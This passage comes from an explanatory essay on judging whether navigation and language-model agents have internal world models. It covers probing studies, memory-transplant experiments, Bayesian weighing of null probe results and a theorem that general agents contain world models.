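| Action values | $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ | It follows directly from the values |
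| Best action | $\pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$ | It can be lost |

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, and $\pi^*(s)$ is the best action in state $s$. The last column is an inference for mazes in which the optimal value determines the shortest-path distance. Of the remaining two abstractions, one preserves the action values under every policy, and the other preserves the best action and its value. Both also determine the distance in these mazes.

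In a long corridor with the goal at its eastern end, the best action is "east" both 5 and 50 steps from the goal, so an agent that stores only the best action can treat the two cells as one. An agent that stores action values can't, but it can merge two cells that are both 5 steps from the goal and have the same good and bad moves, even if only one lies near a dead end. An agent that preserves the dynamics has to keep those cells apart as well, because walking away from the goal has different results in each.

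How little the best action reveals about distance can be calculated for an open grid with n cells to a side and the agent and goal in random cells. Suppose the hidden state contains exactly which moves are optimal and nothing else. This is enough to play perfectly, but the best possible probe for distance, linear or not, has

$$R^2 = \frac{2(n+1)}{n^2+2}$$

which is about 0.20 on an 11×11 grid. The optimal moves show whether the goal is up or down and left or right, but the only thing they reveal about distance is whether the agent already shares a row or column with the goal.

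Walsh and colleagues describe a small grid world in which an agent could choose the best action without even knowing its own vertical position. The action values depend on both coordinates and the state's colour, but the best action depends only on the horizontal coordinate. A probe for vertical position could therefore fail on an agent that never makes a mistake.

The way an agent learned also matters. Walsh and colleagues report that planning within the best-action abstraction can produce a suboptimal policy, while planning within the other four does not. Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience, can also settle on a suboptimal policy if it is given only the best-action groups. This partly supports the premise about agents, because an agent that learns through values needs more than the best action while it is learning. But Walsh and colleagues add that methods that search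 for a policy directly may still work, and after training, an agent may no longer need the extra information to choose its moves.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) looks for abstractions that are sufficient for one fixed agent rather than for all policies. If the agent follows a habit, such an abstraction can omit distinctions that a better agent would need.

### Goal-oriented information in language models

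In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung tested which abstractions language models keep. In their text task, the model moves along a set of containers, picking up and putting down objects until the arrangement matches a target. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 13B succeeded in 88% of cases on one version of the task, and Mistral in 92%. The researchers then trained small neural probes on the hidden state from which the model predicts its next words.

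The probes recovered goal-oriented information well, such as which object to handle next and which direction to go. They mostly failed to recover the complete arrangement of objects, which the model would need to predict the effects of arbitrary actions. A researcher who probed only for that arrangement might have concluded that a model with a 92% success rate did not represent the containers' contents. Li, Cao and Cheung warn that ignoring the level of abstraction can lead to "undue pessimism" about language models' awareness of the world.

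The missing information was also available elsewhere in the network. In the fine-tuned Llama 2 model, probes that read the hidden states at the words naming each object recovered the objects' locations almost perfectly. The model could have retrieved the locations from those states when it needed them, but the study can't establish whether it did, because it tested only what probes could recover.

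Li, Cao and Cheung apply the same reasoning to positive results. In Othello, the set of legal moves reveals most of the board. A probe that recovers the board from a network trained to make legal moves may therefore have found only what the network needs to choose moves, not a general model of the game.

An agent may also keep its model in its weights instead of its hidden state. Wijmans and colleagues trained each of several blind agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, and the agents learned to take nearly the shortest paths. In a new house they never reached the goal. Such an agent starts every trip with an empty memory and senses only its position and heading, so anything it has learned about the house must be in its weights. This could be a layout or just a table of good moves for each position and goal. Probing the agent's hidden states can't easily distinguish the two, since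 the probe can learn the layout from its own training data.

### How much a low score should change the odds

The premise about probes isn't reliable either. Exact coordinates for the agent and the goal can give a linear probe an R² of 0, and a probe with too little training data can miss a distance that the agent encodes linearly. Neither premise holds without exception, so the argument can't prove that an agent has no internal model. But a low R² may still be evidence for that conclusion, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

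$$\frac{P(\text{no model} \mid \text{low})}{P(\text{model} \mid \text{low})} = \frac{P(\text{no model})}{P(\text{model})} \times \frac{P(\text{low} \mid \text{no model})}{P(\text{low} \mid \text{model})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that agents without a model get a low score 95% of the time and agents with a model 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.9, and someone who started out undecided should believe in absence with a probability of 66%. If positive controls show that only 5% of agents with a model would get a low score, the ratio is 19 and the probability rises to 95%. (All these percentages are illustrative.)

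| Probability of absence beforehand | After a low score, ratio 1.9 | After a low score, ratio 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 95% |
| 20% | 32% | 83% |
| 5% | 9% | 50% |

The 50% figure for agents with a model could come from modest doubts about both premises. Suppose 70% of agents with a model encode distance, and the probe finds an encoded distance 70% of the time. The probe then succeeds on 49% of agents with a model and gives a low score on the other 51%.

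This also shows why a positive control on distance isn't enough. It can show that the probe would have found distance if the agent encoded it, but not that an agent with a model would have encoded it. Even with a perfect probe, 30% of agents with a model would still get a low score in this example, so the probability that the agent has no model could rise only to 76%. To reach 95%, the researcher also has to test whether agents with a model encode distance, for instance by probing agents that are known to plan with a map.

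Such tests need many agents. If a researcher probes 20 agents with known models and gets a high score from every one, the true rate of low scores could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). To rule out a rate above 5% at the same confidence level, the researcher would need high scores from 59 agents with no low ones.

Several failed probes are stronger evidence than one only if the probes would fail for different reasons. Five independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, would raise the probability that the agent has no internal model from 50% to 96%. But if all five probes read the same token position and the agent's map is encoded elsewhere, the last four failures add almost no evidence. The failure of every kind of probe that researchers have tried, at many positions and layers, can be strong evidence, though a better probe could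 still overturn the conclusion. A single failed linear probe is much weaker evidence, and Braun, citing Belinkov, calls such a result weak evidence of absence.

### Blind agents with maps and sighted agents without a clear result

The memory transplants by Wijmans and colleagues (2023) are an example of positive evidence for a map that doesn't depend on distance. They copied the memory of a blind agent that had explored a house into a second agent, and scored both agents by success weighted by path length (SPL). A successful trip scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and a failed trip scores 0.

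| Agent | Average SPL |
|---|---|
| First agent, exploring the house | 62.9% |
| Second agent with an empty memory | About 72% |
| Second agent with a memory from an untrained network | About 72% |
| Second agent with the first agent's memory | 85.0% |

The increase from 62.9% to 85.0% overstates the benefit of the copied memory, because the second agent did better than the first even with an empty memory. This is partly because Wijmans and colleagues left out trips on which the first agent failed. The first agent's SPL was about 66% on its successful trips alone. The fairest estimate of what the memory contributed is the 13-point gap between the second agent with the copied memory and the same kind of agent without it.

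Two further results make it unlikely that a gap of this size came from something less than a map, such as a stored list of turns. The copied memory was just as useful for the trip back from the target to the start. And where the first agent had taken an inefficient path, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point the first had visited, or 0.55 metres on the return trip, so the second agent was cutting through space the first had never crossed. Even with its position and heading sensors switched off, the second agent often completed trips of up to about 5 metres.

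They also tested a simpler explanation of the first agent's performance. A classic "bug" algorithm heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits. Even a version that was always given the correct direction to turn, left or right, had an SPL of only 46%. The blind agent does follow walls for much of its trip, but this rule alone can't explain its efficiency.

The memories also contained a map, which a neural network could decode. The researchers trained this decoder to predict which areas within 2.5 metres of the agent's path were open floor. They scored its maps by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. The average IoU in unfamiliar houses was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with an untrained network's. Some of the detail must have come from what the decoder had learned about houses.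 For example, when the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall opposite, as in a corridor.

Even these maps were incomplete. Decoders were worse at recovering the agent's past positions when those positions were on a detour that looped back on itself. Leaving out useless detours helps the second agent take shorter paths. A probe tested only on those parts of the house might recover little and fail to detect the map.

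For agents with a depth camera, the same decoding method gave no clear answer:

| Measure of the decoded map | Trained sighted agent | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Accuracy averaged over open and blocked areas | 61.8% | 53.1% |

The untrained network and the trained agent each did better on one of the two measures. The trained agent's IoU was higher than the blind agent's 32.5%, so without the untrained baseline the result could have looked like a success. These two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the sighted agents were tested in a different set of houses. The memory transplant couldn't settle the question, because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest path and leave a second agent no room to improve.

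Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the experiment doesn't provide convincing evidence either way. They suspect that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution, and a camera may provide one. They add that a sighted agent could store a sparser spatial representation, such as a graph of connected places, and fill in the details from what it sees.

The success with blind agents is a partial positive control, because it shows that the decoding method can work. But the sighted agent has a different network and different inputs, so its memory could hold a map in a form that this decoder handles badly. The null result for the sighted agent supports the narrow claim that good navigation doesn't require a detailed floor plan that is easy to decode from memory. This is a reason to doubt the premise about agents, because a competent agent can look at the layout when needed instead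 of storing it.

### A proof that general agents have world models

An agent's behaviour can also show whether it has an internal model, without the use of probes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

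Their goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Then its choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability with an error of at most

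$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and at most 0.07 for goals of depth 101. An agent that handles longer sequences must therefore have a more accurate model.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. For example, the action "forward" might succeed 70% of the time on a slippery tile. The agent has to try it ten times, and can aim for either at most r successes or more than r. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. An optimal agent prefers "more than 6" (a 65% chance) to "at most 6" (35%), but prefers "at most 7" (62%) to "more than 7" (38%). An observer who sees this switch between 6 and 7 can infer that "forward" succeeds between about 65% and 74% of the time, without looking inside the agent.

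The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities don't change. The agent must also observe the full state and act deterministically. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the result requires δ below one half, and the error bound is somewhat weaker. With P at 0.7, δ at 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the bound is about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for deterministic agents. Cifuentes also shows that a smaller set of goals, in which the agent only chooses between two sequences, is enough.

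No real agent is likely to meet the condition on every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that violate it. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the theoretical bound useless, but a simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

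This result makes it implausible that an agent that reliably carries out long sequences of instructions in its environment has no internal model, whatever the probe's R². It therefore lowers the prior probability that the model is absent. If that prior is 5%, even a well-controlled null result with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises the probability only to 50%.

But most agents in probing studies haven't shown this kind of generality. Reaching a single goal cell counts as one subgoal however many steps it takes, and the theorem sets no limit on the error at a depth of 1. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for goals it must meet immediately after its first action without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. An ordinary navigation task requires many steps but only one subgoal, so neither theorem shows whether the agent needs a model.

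The theorem also doesn't imply that a distance probe will succeed. Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's responses to many different goals, and they point out that those responses are a function of the agent's activations. But the whole model need not be present in the hidden state at any one step. Much of it could be in the weights and affect the hidden state only when a particular goal requires it. The proof also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

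The theorem can't be reversed to prove that an agent has no model. An agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it, and so fail at the goals the theorem requires it to achieve. Richens and colleagues note that probing might succeed on such an agent where their own method doesn't.

### What a claim of absence has to show

A researcher who claims that an agent has no internal model should first specify what is missing. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" covers many kinds of model and that none of them has to capture every aspect of the environment. For example, an agent without an internal floor plan may still have a graph of connected rooms. A probe can test the claim that the hidden state at the last prompt token doesn't contain the positions of the inner walls. The claim that the agent has no model is broader, because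 it also covers the agent's other hidden states, its weights and its behaviour.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives conditions for the opposite claim, that a system does represent a feature. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A probe tests only the first condition. Yetman presents the conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, so showing that one fails doesn't establish that the system has no representation.

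The probes need positive controls that match the real experiment. One option is to train an agent with the same architecture on an additional objective that makes it encode the layout, and to probe it with the same number of mazes. Another is to add an artificial distance signal of known strength to the real agent's hidden states and find the weakest signal the probe can detect. Braun's test for benchmark questions in training data shows why the control should use real hidden states. In simulations, the test could detect a difference of one or two percentage points in probe accuracy 80% of the time, but they didn't show how unstable its correction for surface features would be on real models. Braun found no contamination but therefore left open whether models have an internal signal of familiarity.

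The researcher also has to check whether the agent encodes a model in some form other than distance. If probes recover the agent's position, the goal and the walls, a low R² for distance can't support the claim that the agent has no information about the layout. Arghal and colleagues decoded maps from GPT-OSS-20B that already rule out the strongest version of that claim for their agent, even though the maps were inaccurate about the walls. Interventions on the hidden state can add evidence, but a patch that changes nothing needs a positive control, just as a failed probe does.

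Finally, the agent's behaviour should fit the cruder mechanism proposed in place of a model. The researcher should write that mechanism as a rule and test it in mazes where the rule and a planner would make different moves. For example, the researcher could let the agent learn a maze, then open a shortcut or close a door and tell the agent about the change. An agent that follows a fixed habit will keep to its old route, while one that plans with a model can change course before reaching the change. If the rule predicts the agent's moves in new mazes, including its mistakes, that is direct evidence for a cruder mechanism, which a low R² can't provide.

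The bug algorithm failed a test of this kind as an explanation of the blind agent's behavior. GPT-OSS-20B's equal performance on rotated and reflected grids is still compatible with a rule such as "head for the goal and go around walls". Testing that rule would require mazes in which the best first move leads away from the goal. To support the rule, the agent would have to fail where the rule fails, and even then the researcher would need to check that the agent wasn't planning badly with an internal model.
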